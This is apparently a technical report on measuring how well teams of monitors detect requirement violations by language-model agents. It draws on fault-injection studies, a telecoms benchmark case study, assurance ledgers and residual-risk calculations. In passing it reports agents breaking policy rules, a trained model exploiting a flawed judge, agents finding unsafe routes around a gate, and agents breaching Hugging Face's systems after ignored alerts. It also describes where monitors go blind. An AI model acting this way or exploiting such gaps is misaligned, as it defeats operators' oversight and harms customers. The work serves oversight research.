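For k = 9, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent expected for independent voters.

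If two monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.391 and each missed 10 per cent of violations, both would miss about 4.5 per cent (1 per cent plus 0.391 × 9 per cent). This is close to the 5 per cent in the example above, though Kohli's task is very different from detecting violations. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. However, Kohli found that grouping items by human disagreement explained only a small part of the gap between actual and expected accuracy. A separate task, choosing the better of two answers, gave a similar result of 2.0 effective votes.

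Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could tell which one without knowing the answer. Similarly, letting any one of 15 monitors raise an alarm would reduce misses, but operators would have to deal with the false alarms of all 15.

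The same test found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. This figure can't be used for monitors that report only "met" or "broken", because two such monitors that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. Only the rate at which both are wrong matters. A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes that rate. Of the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it is the share where both give the same wrong answer. For four pairs of models answering difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent. A particular pair is therefore worth measuring directly, since an average over many models may be a poor guide to it.

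Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. It also found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although no direct relationship between them is publicly known. A monitor may also share errors with the agent it checks, in which case it is likely to accept the result when the agent misreads a requirement.

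### Faults in teams of language-model agents

Several 2026 studies inject ordinary faults into agent systems. They measure different things, and none of their main figures is the probability of detecting a violation of a given requirement.

Zhou and colleagues ran three kinds of team on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair. They altered messages on the way from one agent to another, by removing part of the content, changing it, delaying it, or losing the message entirely. A failure was "silent" if the run continued without an immediate rejection or stop and then failed. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 1,722 were silent, or 20.7 per cent. The share depended heavily on the fault:

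| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| A request for work is lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence for the final decision is lost or misses its deadline | 0% |

In one run, a message reached the verifying agent with three required fields missing. It was still readable, and the verifier accepted it.

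The remaining 79.3 per cent isn't a detection probability, because a run that stops when a message never arrives has given a signal even if no monitor identified what went wrong. The share also depends on how many other failures occur, since its denominator contains only failures. Two of the team structures show this. In the first, each message had a single route. The second had an extra route that took the worker's evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision. On matched runs, silent failures made up 17.6 per cent of all runs in the first structure and 16.6 per cent in the second. But the extra route prevented many other failures, so the silent share of failures rose from 18.6 to 51.6 per cent.

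Judging the verifier by final results can also hide missed faults. In a smaller experiment with the extra route, every task succeeded despite the injected faults, yet agents accepted faulty evidence during 97.2 per cent of the runs.

The extra route helped only when the fault didn't affect it too. Zhou and colleagues tested a safeguard that checked the evidence and fetched it again if it found a problem. In the single-route team, the safeguard raised successes from 0 to 18 of 18 when the fault affected only the first delivery, but it didn't help when the fault also affected the second. This is another joint miss, caused by a shared communication path.

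### Naming the fault from a record

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring detection for separate requirements. They injected ten kinds of fault into five agent systems, 25 times each, and asked language models to diagnose the resulting records. Each model could name up to three candidates from a list of the ten faults and "no fault". The table shows how often the true fault was among them for the largest of the small models and for the most capable model tested:

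| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| A request to another agent times out | 20 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| A tool takes about 15 seconds longer | 9 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| An agent keeps repeating the same tool call | 6 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 3 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| A tool's answer has altered content | 5 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
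| A safety check passes a request that it should block | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

A monitor can miss a violation even when it has the evidence, as happened with the repeated tool call. The records listed how many times each identical call occurred, but the models rarely drew the right conclusion. A simple rule that counts repeated calls might do much better, though it would have to ignore harmless repetition. Zhang and colleagues leave testing such rules to later work.

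The skipped safety check is different because a forged "pass" looks exactly like a genuine one unless the reader can judge whether the request should have been blocked. A monitor that lacks the policy or the request isn't qualified for this requirement, so its misses reflect missing information. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a normal run with the same input for comparison. This raised detection of overfull contexts by 55 percentage points for Qwen3-14B but didn't help with skipped safety checks. They explain that a normal check also passes a harmless request. But skipping the check on a harmless request lets nothing forbidden through, so it's unclear whether there was a violation to detect.

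The scores understate the probability of detection when a model detects a problem but names the wrong fault, because it gets no credit. They overstate it when a model ranks "no fault" first but still gets credit because the true fault is second or third.

### Unreliable teammates

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested how an agent deals with bad information from its colleagues. (The lead author is not the Huang of the telecoms study.) A main agent had to choose among three candidates, such as applicants for a job, by questioning agents that each held part of the evidence. In each faulty version of a task, one colleague answered about the wrong context, gave too little detail, or ignored the first request. Thirteen models each attempted 1,000 tasks in all versions. Three of them achieved these accuracies:

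| Main agent | No fault | Wrong context | Too little detail | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |

In the wrong-context version, a colleague might report a background check from April when the main agent needed the one from March. GPT-5.6 Sol followed up in 46.6 per cent of these tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 90.8 per cent. The follow-up rate is a closer measure of detection than accuracy, which also depends on what the agent does after noticing a problem. When Huang and colleagues told six models exactly how to correct the problem, four came close to their normal accuracy and two remained far below it. But an agent may also notice a problem and do nothing, or follow up for some other reason.

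A general warning that some colleagues might be unreliable hardly helped the four models that received it. Their accuracy with a single faulty colleague changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Scores on single faults didn't predict accuracy when all three faults occurred in one task. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 19.6 per cent, whereas multiplying its three single-fault scores gives about 34 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved 45.2 per cent, whereas the same calculation gives 65 per cent. A monitoring team that has tested its monitors on one violation at a time should therefore also test some combinations.

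*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar contrast between obvious and plausible faults. Five agent configurations passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about half of those in which it returned poor data. The paper reports the agents' pass rates and does not count alarms separately.

### Measuring detection per requirement

None of these studies starts from a requirement set, assigns monitors to its requirements and reports how many violations of each requirement they detect. Tools for injecting faults do exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that can alter messages between agents, language model calls and tool calls, and that keeps matching records of normal and faulty runs. Users still have to inspect those records themselves. To measure detection per requirement, they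 would also need to test whether each fault broke a listed requirement and record which monitor raised an alarm about it.

For the invented team, such a study would test 12 covered requirements. It would count confirmed violations and detections separately for each requirement, and include enough normal runs to estimate how often each monitor raises false alarms. For the five requirements with three monitors each, all three monitors would have to be tested on the same violations, because their separate miss rates don't determine how many violations all three miss.

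## Recorded runs: merging evidence about language-model agents

Fault injection tests a monitor on violations that engineers cause, while recordings of ordinary runs contain the violations that agents commit on their own and show how often each requirement applied. Huang's telecoms study applies several checking methods to the same recordings and determines what the combined results establish.

The recordings come from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which a language model serves simulated customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 114 telecoms tasks four times each, for a total of 456 runs, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The requirement set consists of 20 rules drawn from the telecoms company's policy and troubleshooting guide. People audited the rules and repaired two of them.

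### What the assessor, the agent and the gate can decide

Huang distinguishes three viewpoints. An assessor reads the complete log after the run and may have extra records, such as which fault the benchmark gave the customer's phone. The agent has only the text it has received and produced so far, plus the action it is about to take. A gate is a program between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the gate has the same information as the agent and can refuse the call.

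The assessor, the agent and the gate can all apply the rule against restoring a phone line after a record has shown that its contract has ended. The assessor searches the log for such a record followed by a restoration. The agent and the gate can look back for the record when the agent is about to restore the line, as long as they have kept it. None of the three can apply the version of the rule that depends on whether the contract has really ended, because they cannot observe that.

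Other rules can be checked or enforced from fewer viewpoints. One requires the agent to run a diagnostic after every repair to a device. The assessor can check this, but a gate can't enforce it, because refusing calls doesn't make the agent run a diagnostic. Four of the 20 rules depend on which fault the phone has. The rule checker gets the fault from the benchmark's task records, which the agent never sees. If the conversation didn't reveal the fault either, an assessor without those records could decide only the other 16 rules.

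A monitor with the agent's viewpoint can also check the agent's reasons for acting. A support checker keeps a graph of the facts the agent has read and the conclusions that depend on them. If a later reading contradicts a fact, the checker withdraws that fact and everything that depends on it. An action has support only if the checker has not withdrawn its justification or anything the justification depends on.

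In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB and said there was plenty left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for two dollars. It had checked the usage and the price, and the top-up was below the 2 GB limit, so it broke none of the rules about top-ups. But the only reason to sell a top-up was that the data had run out, and the agent had already found that it hadn't.

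### From 231 flagged runs to 407

The benchmark's own check compares the outcome of each run with the expected one. Huang starts with the runs that fail it and adds the other methods one at a time:

| Method | What it flags | Runs flagged | Running total | Flagged by this method alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | The run didn't end as the task required | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | The agent broke one of 19 rules | 338 | 391 | 95 |
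| Support checker | An action or claim lacked support | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Prefix monitor | The run so far resembles runs that fail the outcome check | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The number of runs each method adds to the running total depends on the order in which the methods are counted. The support checker adds ten runs when it comes third, but the prefix monitor also flags five of them. The methods other than the rule checker flag 312 runs in total.

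The outcome check passed 22 of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line after a record had shown that the contract was over. In one of those 22, the record gave an end date of 31 January 2025. After the customer paid an overdue bill, the agent restored the line and then handed the customer over to a human colleague. The run got full marks because the task required only the hand-over.

The support checker in this experiment is a simplified stand-in with two fixed tests. The first requires an agent that says at the end that the fault is fixed to have run a successful diagnostic after its last change. The second requires an agent that sells a top-up to have read that the data had run out. Of the 117 flagged runs, 112 failed the first test and five failed the second.

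The prefix monitor is meant to give early warning, so the number of runs it adds understates its usefulness. In one run, the agent took 107 steps without fixing a picture-messaging fault that had six causes. The monitor raised an alarm at step 4, long before the outcome check could have failed the run.

### Why an unflagged run may not be compliant

The number of remaining runs, 49, depends on which checks were in use. The rule checker's count of 338 flagged runs excludes violations of one formatting rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The agent broke that rule in 452 of the 456 runs, so counting it would leave at most four runs unflagged, with no change in the agent's behaviour.

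Leaving out a formatting rule is reasonable when looking for serious faults. But the list could also be missing a serious requirement, and Huang gives an example that all four methods would miss. In it, somebody misleads an agent by showing it only selected true facts. The agent breaks no listed rule, and the support checker accepts the facts as grounds for the action. The fault lies in what the agent wasn't shown, which no listed requirement covers.

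### Why a flag may not be a violation

The methods flag different things, and only the rule checker is meant to flag broken rules. In one run that failed the outcome check, the agent worked for 49 steps, broke none of the 19 rules and never fixed the fault. An action without support can still turn out to be right.

The six runs that only the prefix monitor flagged are even weaker evidence. Huang trained the monitor to predict which runs would fail the outcome check, and these runs passed it, so by that standard they are false alarms. The other three methods flag 401 runs, which is the better count of runs in which a check reported a specific problem.

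Rule violations can also be uncertain when a language model judges them. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's judgements with labels from two of the authors on 208 cases, under four rules for a flight-booking agent. The model agreed with the labels in only 39.6 per cent of cases. None of its flags was right for a rule about getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking.

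That error mattered because Mishra and colleagues were using the judge's verdicts to train another model to provoke violations. As one version of that model trained, the judge went from flagging 133 violations of the confirmation rule to flagging 302, but a fixed test confirmed none of them. The model had apparently learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Other judges did much better. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 passed the outcome check but a language model flagged it for breaking procedure, and confirms the violation in 30. A judge's reliability on one set of rules is therefore poor evidence of its reliability on another.

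Ordinary programs can also produce false labels. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that an early rule checker for τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, matched each tool call to its result by ID. Most recordings reuse IDs, so the checker paired some completed actions with unrelated results. A second implementation of every rule exposed the mistake.

The rule checker for the telecoms runs also has a second implementation, and the two agree on all 9,120 combinations of rule and run. This is good evidence that the code implements the rules correctly. But both implementations are based on the same rule texts, so they would share any misreading of the company's policy in those texts.

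### An overlap of 161 runs

Agreement between two methods looks like confirmation. The prefix monitor and the outcome check flagged 161 of the same runs, although only about 93 would be expected if their flags were unrelated:

> 183 × 231 / 456 = 92.7

The excess arises because the monitor was trained to repeat the outcome check's verdicts. If the check wrongly failed some kind of run, the monitor would probably learn to flag that kind of run too. Their agreement shows that the monitor learned its task fairly well, but it adds no independent evidence about whether the agent did anything wrong.

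The rule checker and the outcome check share 178 runs, close to the 171 expected if the two were unrelated. They seem to measure mostly different things, which is why adding the rule checker raised the total so much. Huang uses these expected counts for comparison, not as a significance test, because four attempts at the same task are not independent.

In a second set of recordings, GPT-4.1 was the agent and broke the ended-contract rule in 22 runs. A monitor trained on outcomes again missed every violation. One trained on rule violations in general flagged all 22, and one trained only on the ended-contract rule flagged 20.

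### The assurance ledger

Counting flagged runs doesn't show which requirements the evidence supports. For that, Huang proposes an assurance ledger with an entry for each obligation. An entry names the system and the requirement, states when a run exercises the requirement, and sets a standard of acceptance. There are three kinds of standard:

- **Exact:** the system meets the requirement on every run it can produce, under stated assumptions.
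- **Suite:** at least a chosen number of runs in a named collection exercised the requirement, and none broke it.
- **Risk:** the probability of a violation is below a stated limit, with stated confidence, for a named distribution of tasks.

An obligation is established if the evidence meets its standard. It is addressed but not established if one of the available methods could supply the right kind of evidence but the evidence is missing or falls short. If no available method could supply it, the obligation is unaddressed. Some of the entries for the telecoms agent are:

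| Obligation | Standard | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the rules, such as making at most one tool call per message | Suite | Established | Runs exercised each rule and none broke it |
| The other 13 rules | Suite | Addressed, not established | Each was broken at least once |
| Every checked action has support | Suite | Addressed, not established | 117 runs contain an unsupported action or claim |
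| With a gate, no restoration after a record shows an ended contract | Exact | Established, under assumptions | The gate refuses every such call |
| The risk of breaking any of the rules is below a limit | Risk | Unaddressed | No method estimates it |
| No restoration after a contract has actually ended | Exact | Unaddressed | No source reads the true state |

The ended-contract rule has two results because adding a gate changes the system. The agent without a gate broke the rule in 30 runs. With a gate, the agent cannot break the rule if every restoration call passes through the gate and the gate keeps the relevant records. This guarantee applies only to the system with the gate.

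The evidence about the other 19 rules doesn't apply to the gated system either. When Huang replayed the gate on the recorded calls, it refused all 30 restorations, but nobody resumed the runs to see what the agent would do next. The agent might hand the customer over to a colleague, or it might break another rule. In a τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues review, blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result needs replication.

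The suite standard is deliberately modest. The agent never broke the rule of one tool call per message in 456 runs, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its violation rate is still 2.6 per cent if the 114 tasks are treated as the independent units. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower the limit to 0.66 per cent, which is too optimistic. Both limits assume that real customers bring problems like those in the benchmark.

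Limits for several rules can be added, but the result weakens quickly. If seven rules each had a limit of 2.6 per cent, the risk of breaking at least one would be at most about 18 per cent. Confidence in that combined limit would fall to 65 per cent, because each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

Nor can a good outcome score replace a limit on violations. Huang sets out the relation as follows:

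> Risk of a violation ≤ risk of failing the outcome check + risk of a violation that the outcome check passes

The last term can be large. In the recordings, 160 of the 456 runs (35 per cent) passed the outcome check but broke at least one of the 19 rules. Improving the outcome score does not necessarily reduce that share.

### Coverage of runs and coverage of requirements

The 407 flagged runs are 89 per cent of the total, but this isn't the share of requirements that the methods cover. If the agent improved and the methods stayed the same, the percentage would fall. The counts for individual rules answer other questions. Huang reports the counts, from which these percentages follow:

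| What the percentage counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that at least one method flagged | 407 / 456 | 89% |
| Rules that the rule checker can decide | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| Rules that at least one run exercised | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| Rules that runs exercised and never broke | 7 / 20 | 35% |
| Combinations of rule and run in which the run exercised the rule | 3,923 / 9,120 | 43% |

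A violation rate should also be calculated over only the runs that exercised the rule. The ended-contract rule was exercised in 32 of 456 runs, since no record in the others showed an ended contract. The agent broke the rule in 30 of those 32 runs, or 94 per cent. Dividing by all 456 runs gives 6.6 per cent, which could make the violations look like occasional lapses.

### Rules that no run exercised

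If a rule says "whenever A happens, do B" and A never happens in any run, a checker will report no violations, even if the agent would not have done B. This is vacuous satisfaction, which hardware engineers look for. The suite standard avoids it by requiring at least one run that exercised the rule.

This can easily happen, as it did with the flight-booking agent that Mishra and colleagues tested. The agent had 20 rules to follow, and a second language model played a customer who tried to make the agent break them. In one conversation, the customer repeatedly asked for eight seats. The agent never called the booking tool, so the check on the maximum number of passengers had no booking to examine. In one evaluation, the agent made 461 flight searches but only three bookings and no cancellations.

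Mishra and colleagues define coverage as the share of rules that the agent broke at least once. The agent broke one of the 20 rules when tested with randomly chosen customer scenarios, seven with an untrained language model, and 12 with the best trained models. The highest count fell to 11 when fixed tests replaced the unreliable judge. Coverage defined this way measures how many weaknesses the tester found. A rule that the agent obeyed under pressure counts the same as one that never applied, so a perfect agent would have a coverage of zero.

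*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) distinguishes these cases for "skills", which are documents that tell an agent how to do a kind of work. (This is the same Huang as in the telecoms study.) For example, one skill tells the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. If the agent never adds such values, the rule is not covered. Otherwise it is covered, and the verdict is "pass" if the agent used formulas and "fail" if it didn't.

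They extracted 4,283 rules from 202 skills and examined runs on 87 tasks by five combinations of model and agent software. On average, the runs exercised 38.7 to 45.5 per cent of the rules that applied to their tasks' skills. Even successful runs exercised only 50 to 61 per cent. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled which rules each run had exercised, and its labels matched human labels in 318 of 359 sampled cases.

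These figures are far lower than the 100 per cent for the telecoms rules, but Tan and colleagues count a rule again for each task whose skills contain it. The 100 per cent counts a rule as covered if at least one of 456 runs exercised it. The telecoms figure is 43 per cent if each combination of rule and run is counted separately, which is within the range Tan and colleagues report. The rules and tasks are too different for this match to mean much, but the drop from 100 to 43 per cent shows how much the counting method can change the result.

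Other studies ask whether the tests put enough pressure on each rule:

| Source | What counts as covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | At least one run exercised the rule | 20 of 20 rules |
| Tan and colleagues | The run exercised the rule, counted for each task | 38.7–45.5% |
| Mishra and colleagues | The agent broke the rule at least once | 1 to 12 of 20 rules |
| Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* | At least three tasks contain a customer request that conflicts with the rule | 31% or 46%, depending on the judge |

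Koren and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. They require a conflict because nearly every task is relevant to most of the rules, so counting relevance would give almost any benchmark nearly full coverage. They infer from the low scores that a substantial share of the rules goes unchallenged by any task. That doesn't follow when the threshold is three tasks, because a rule that only one or two tasks challenge also counts as uncovered.

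Coverage is easier to achieve when the tests are written from the rules. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) generates safety tests from the clauses of AI companies' usage policies and reports that the tests cover 100 per cent of the clauses. An existing test set covers only 46 per cent of the clauses in OpenAI's policy. But a single test of a clause may leave most ways of breaking it untried.

### Successful runs that broke a rule

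Several studies report how many runs achieved the required outcome but broke a rule on the way. For the telecoms runs, the figure follows from the overlap between the rule checker and the outcome check:

| Source | Successful runs | Broke a rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*: customer service, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 48 | 83% |
| Huang: telecoms, 19 rules | 225 | 160 | 71% |
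| *BABA-Bench* (2026): acting on behalf of patients | 921 | 254 | 28% |
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026): airline, no gate | 189 | 10 | 5% |

The agents can't be ranked by these shares, because the studies check different rules. Sharma and colleagues include the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke it in 128 of 140 runs, while OpenAI's o4-mini never did. An agent's message style can therefore account for much of a high violation rate. Sharma and colleagues also note that their checks overlap, so one mistake can lower several scores.

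The airline figure is low for a different reason. The success check there compares the final state of the database with the expected one, so a run that makes a forbidden change to a booking often fails. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* points out that this doesn't hold for airline tasks in general, citing another study in which 17 of 98 successful runs broke a rule.

Successful runs can break rules more often when tasks are harder. In *BABA-Bench*, 11 per cent of successful runs on the easiest tasks broke a rule, compared with 45 per cent on the hardest. An average over easy tasks may therefore understate how often an agent breaks rules on hard ones.

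Some outcome checks can't detect certain violations. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) gives three pairs of τ³-bench runs in which both runs get full marks from the official check. In one pair, the agent refuses a cancellation that the customer isn't entitled to in one run and agrees to it in the other. The pairs were chosen to show the problem, so they don't indicate how common it is.

### From checking methods to a team of monitors

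The telecoms results come from one model in one domain, under one reading of one company's policy, and nearly all the checking took place after the runs had ended. The ledger's logic describes one run at a time, so it cannot express some requirements. For example, checking whether an agent always treats the same request the same way requires comparing several runs.

The rule checker has the complete log and the task records, so it can decide all 20 rules alone and none of them is split. The methods are therefore not a team of monitors with partial views. Adding methods helps because they look for different kinds of failure, so the gains don't measure how much monitors would benefit from sharing what they see.

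The same recordings could test that. Suppose one monitor received only the messages between the agent and the customer, and another only the tool calls and their results. The second monitor could still decide the rule about ended contracts. Neither monitor alone could decide the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, so that rule would become a split requirement. Sorting all 20 rules this way would give individual and pooled coverage for a real requirement set, and the recordings would show how many of the recorded violations each monitor could have caught.

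## Deployment decisions: what a coverage report can support

Suppose a phone company has to decide whether a team of AI agents may serve its customers without a person approving each action. The company can use a coverage count to judge how much weight to give a week without alarms. But the decision depends on how often the agents break requirements and how much harm follows, and the count measures neither. Agents that broke a requirement every hour could do great harm even if the monitors caught every violation, because some harm happens before anyone can react, while agents that never broke one would be safe without any monitors.

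### Adding up the residual risk

Ordinary risk arithmetic can combine these quantities. For each requirement, multiply the number of violations per year (v), the harm from each violation (h) and the team's miss rate (1 − d, where d is its detection probability). Then add the results:

> Residual risk = v₁ × h₁ × (1 − d₁) + v₂ × h₂ × (1 − d₂) + …

This applies the usual definition of risk to a requirement set and isn't a published measure of coverage. The value of d is 0 for unobservable and unassigned requirements, and for split requirements if the monitors don't share what they see. Zero is cautious because a team may catch some violations of an unobservable requirement, for example when some errors set off a siren and others don't. A higher value needs test results to support it.

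Suppose the phone company has 100 requirements. The agents break each of 99 routine ones once a year, at a cost of $10 per violation. The last requirement is that they never cut off a line that a customer's medical alarm depends on. They break it once in ten years on average, and the company values the harm at $100,000. Two monitoring teams are on offer, and each detects 90 per cent of the violations of any requirement it covers:

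| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements covered | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Routine, covered | 99 × $10 × 0.1 = $99 | 89 × $10 × 0.1 = $89 |
| Routine, not covered | None | 10 × $10 = $100 |
| Medical alarm lines | 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000 | 0.1 × $100,000 × 0.1 = $1,000 |
| Residual risk per year | $10,099 | $1,189 |

Team A covers more requirements but leaves about 8.5 times as much risk, because the one requirement it misses is the medical alarm.

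The company would have to guess some of these numbers, but rough guesses are enough to rank the teams. Team A is riskier as long as unmonitored violations of the medical alarm requirement would cost more than $100 a year, which is the total for the ten routine requirements that Team B doesn't monitor. The estimate is $10,000, so it could be nearly 100 times too high without changing the ranking.

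The sum also helps in deciding what to improve. If Team B covered the ten remaining routine requirements, its coverage would rise to 100 per cent and its residual risk would fall by $90. If it instead detected 99 per cent of medical alarm violations, up from 90 per cent, its coverage would stay at 90 per cent and its residual risk would fall by $900.

Expected harms can be added even if violations tend to occur together, but the sum counts the same damage twice if one mistake breaks two requirements and both entries include that damage. The sum is also an average: Team B's $1,000 a year represents one undetected medical alarm violation per century, which the company may reasonably worry about more than a steady loss of $1,000 a year.

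The formula assumes that every alarm prevents the harm. If responses succeed only half the time, Team B prevents 45 per cent of the harm from medical alarm violations, and its residual risk from those violations rises from $1,000 to $5,500.

An incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows why the response to an alert matters. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that testing continued after the alert, and that an internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet.

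### How an assurance case handles doubts

A new system may have no records from which to estimate violation rates. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers also write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. An assurance case extends the idea to other claims, such as security.

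*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for an assurance case to provide two judgements: how safe the system is, and how confident we can be in that assessment. The residual-risk sum estimates only the first. If Team B's medical alarm monitor detected all of 50 injected violations, its miss rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate the risk would be $580 a year, whereas the observed miss rate of zero gives a risk of $0.

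In Assurance 2.0, the top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. The smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one. For example, "the team detects violations of all 100 requirements" doesn't follow from 100 successful tests of separate monitors unless the monitors can also run at the same time without slowing one another down. That condition therefore needs its own claim and evidence.

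Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measurement from the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. For example, a test team might measure that a monitor raised an alarm in all 50 tests. The useful claim, that the monitor will raise an alarm when an agent cuts off a medical alarm line, follows only if the tests resemble real violations.

A doubt about any step goes into the case as a claim, called a defeater. Suppose all 50 tests used customer records with a tick-box for medical alarms, while older records mention the alarm only in a free-text note. The defeater is "the monitor doesn't recognise alarms in older records". The engineers can refute it by testing the monitor on older records. If the monitor fails, they can repair it and test again, or somebody can accept the problem as a residual risk. Every doubt must be refuted or accepted before the case is finished. Refuted doubts stay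 on file so that a later evaluator with the same worry can find the answer.

Under a rule requiring at least 95 per cent coverage, Team A passes and Team B fails. But an assurance case for Team A would require somebody to accept in writing that no monitor checks whether agents cut off medical alarms, which is harder to sign than a form reporting 99 per cent coverage.

Assurance cases also have weaknesses. Reviewers may disagree about whether the evidence refutes a doubt, whereas a percentage rule gives everyone the same answer once they agree on the count. Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards, and suggest that evaluators also consider counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe.

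The company could combine the two approaches by requiring a qualified monitor for every critical requirement and a minimum percentage coverage of the routine ones. Team A would fail the first condition. Team B would meet it and covers 89 of the 99 routine requirements, or 90 per cent.

A coverage report can inform a deployment decision, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat that as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. For example, they cite a judgement that the tolerable risk of death from autonomous vehicles is 100 times lower than from accidents that human drivers cause.

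### Arguments over a single figure

The reasons for reporting a single percentage are mostly practical. A buyer comparing two suppliers, or a regulator following one system for years, needs comparable figures. An auditor can recompute "12 of 20" from the list of requirements and assignments, whereas assessing a long assurance case takes expert judgement. A fixed minimum percentage also leaves developers less room to argue afterwards that an awkward gap doesn't matter.

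These advantages depend on everyone using the same list, formula and assumptions about what the monitors observe. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, shows the problems that arise otherwise. OpenAI has proposed limits on AI capabilities based partly on it, but the company's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own values, which come from its internal code. Coverage percentages from two developers with private requirement lists would have the same problems. If the lists are public, an auditor can check six class totals about as easily as one percentage.

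The main objection to a single coverage figure is that it hides the worst gap, as it does for Team A. Every summary leaves something out, and a single figure is defensible if readers also get the list of gaps. But a contract that sets only a minimum percentage gives nobody a reason to read that list.

Teams can also raise a single coverage figure by splitting easy requirements. If the invented team with 12 of 20 requirements covered divides one covered requirement into five, its coverage rises from 60 to 67 per cent (16 of 24), although its monitors haven't changed. Fixing the list before counting prevents this, but lists sometimes have to change for good reasons. The residual-risk sum is less sensitive to splitting. If detection is the same, one requirement that the agents break five times a year at $10 a time adds as much to the sum as five requirements that are each broken once a year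 at $10.

A more serious objection is that a coverage report leaves out requirements nobody wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures arose because the requirements didn't address all the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control system, the developers had not addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor. A team of monitors could have covered every written requirement and still missed that danger.

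OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same difficulty during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring.

Neither the coverage percentage nor the residual-risk sum accounts for requirements that are missing from the list. But a report can include the number of listed requirements that were added only after an incident. If six of 20 arose from incidents in the past year, the list is probably still incomplete. A year without additions suggests a more complete list, but only if somebody was looking for new hazards.

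A single percentage therefore seems suitable for tracking one team's coverage of a fixed list of requirements, but it is a poor basis for approving a deployment because approval may depend on one requirement.

### Shares of workloads and shares of requirements

OpenAI described its monitoring several times in 2026, usually by listing the workloads it covers. A workload is a job such as a training run, a test or an employee's use of a coding agent. In its August technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set the goal of monitoring "all workloads where the model is connected to tools". Earlier efforts had concentrated on internal coding rather than research. The monitors check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and other misbehaviour.

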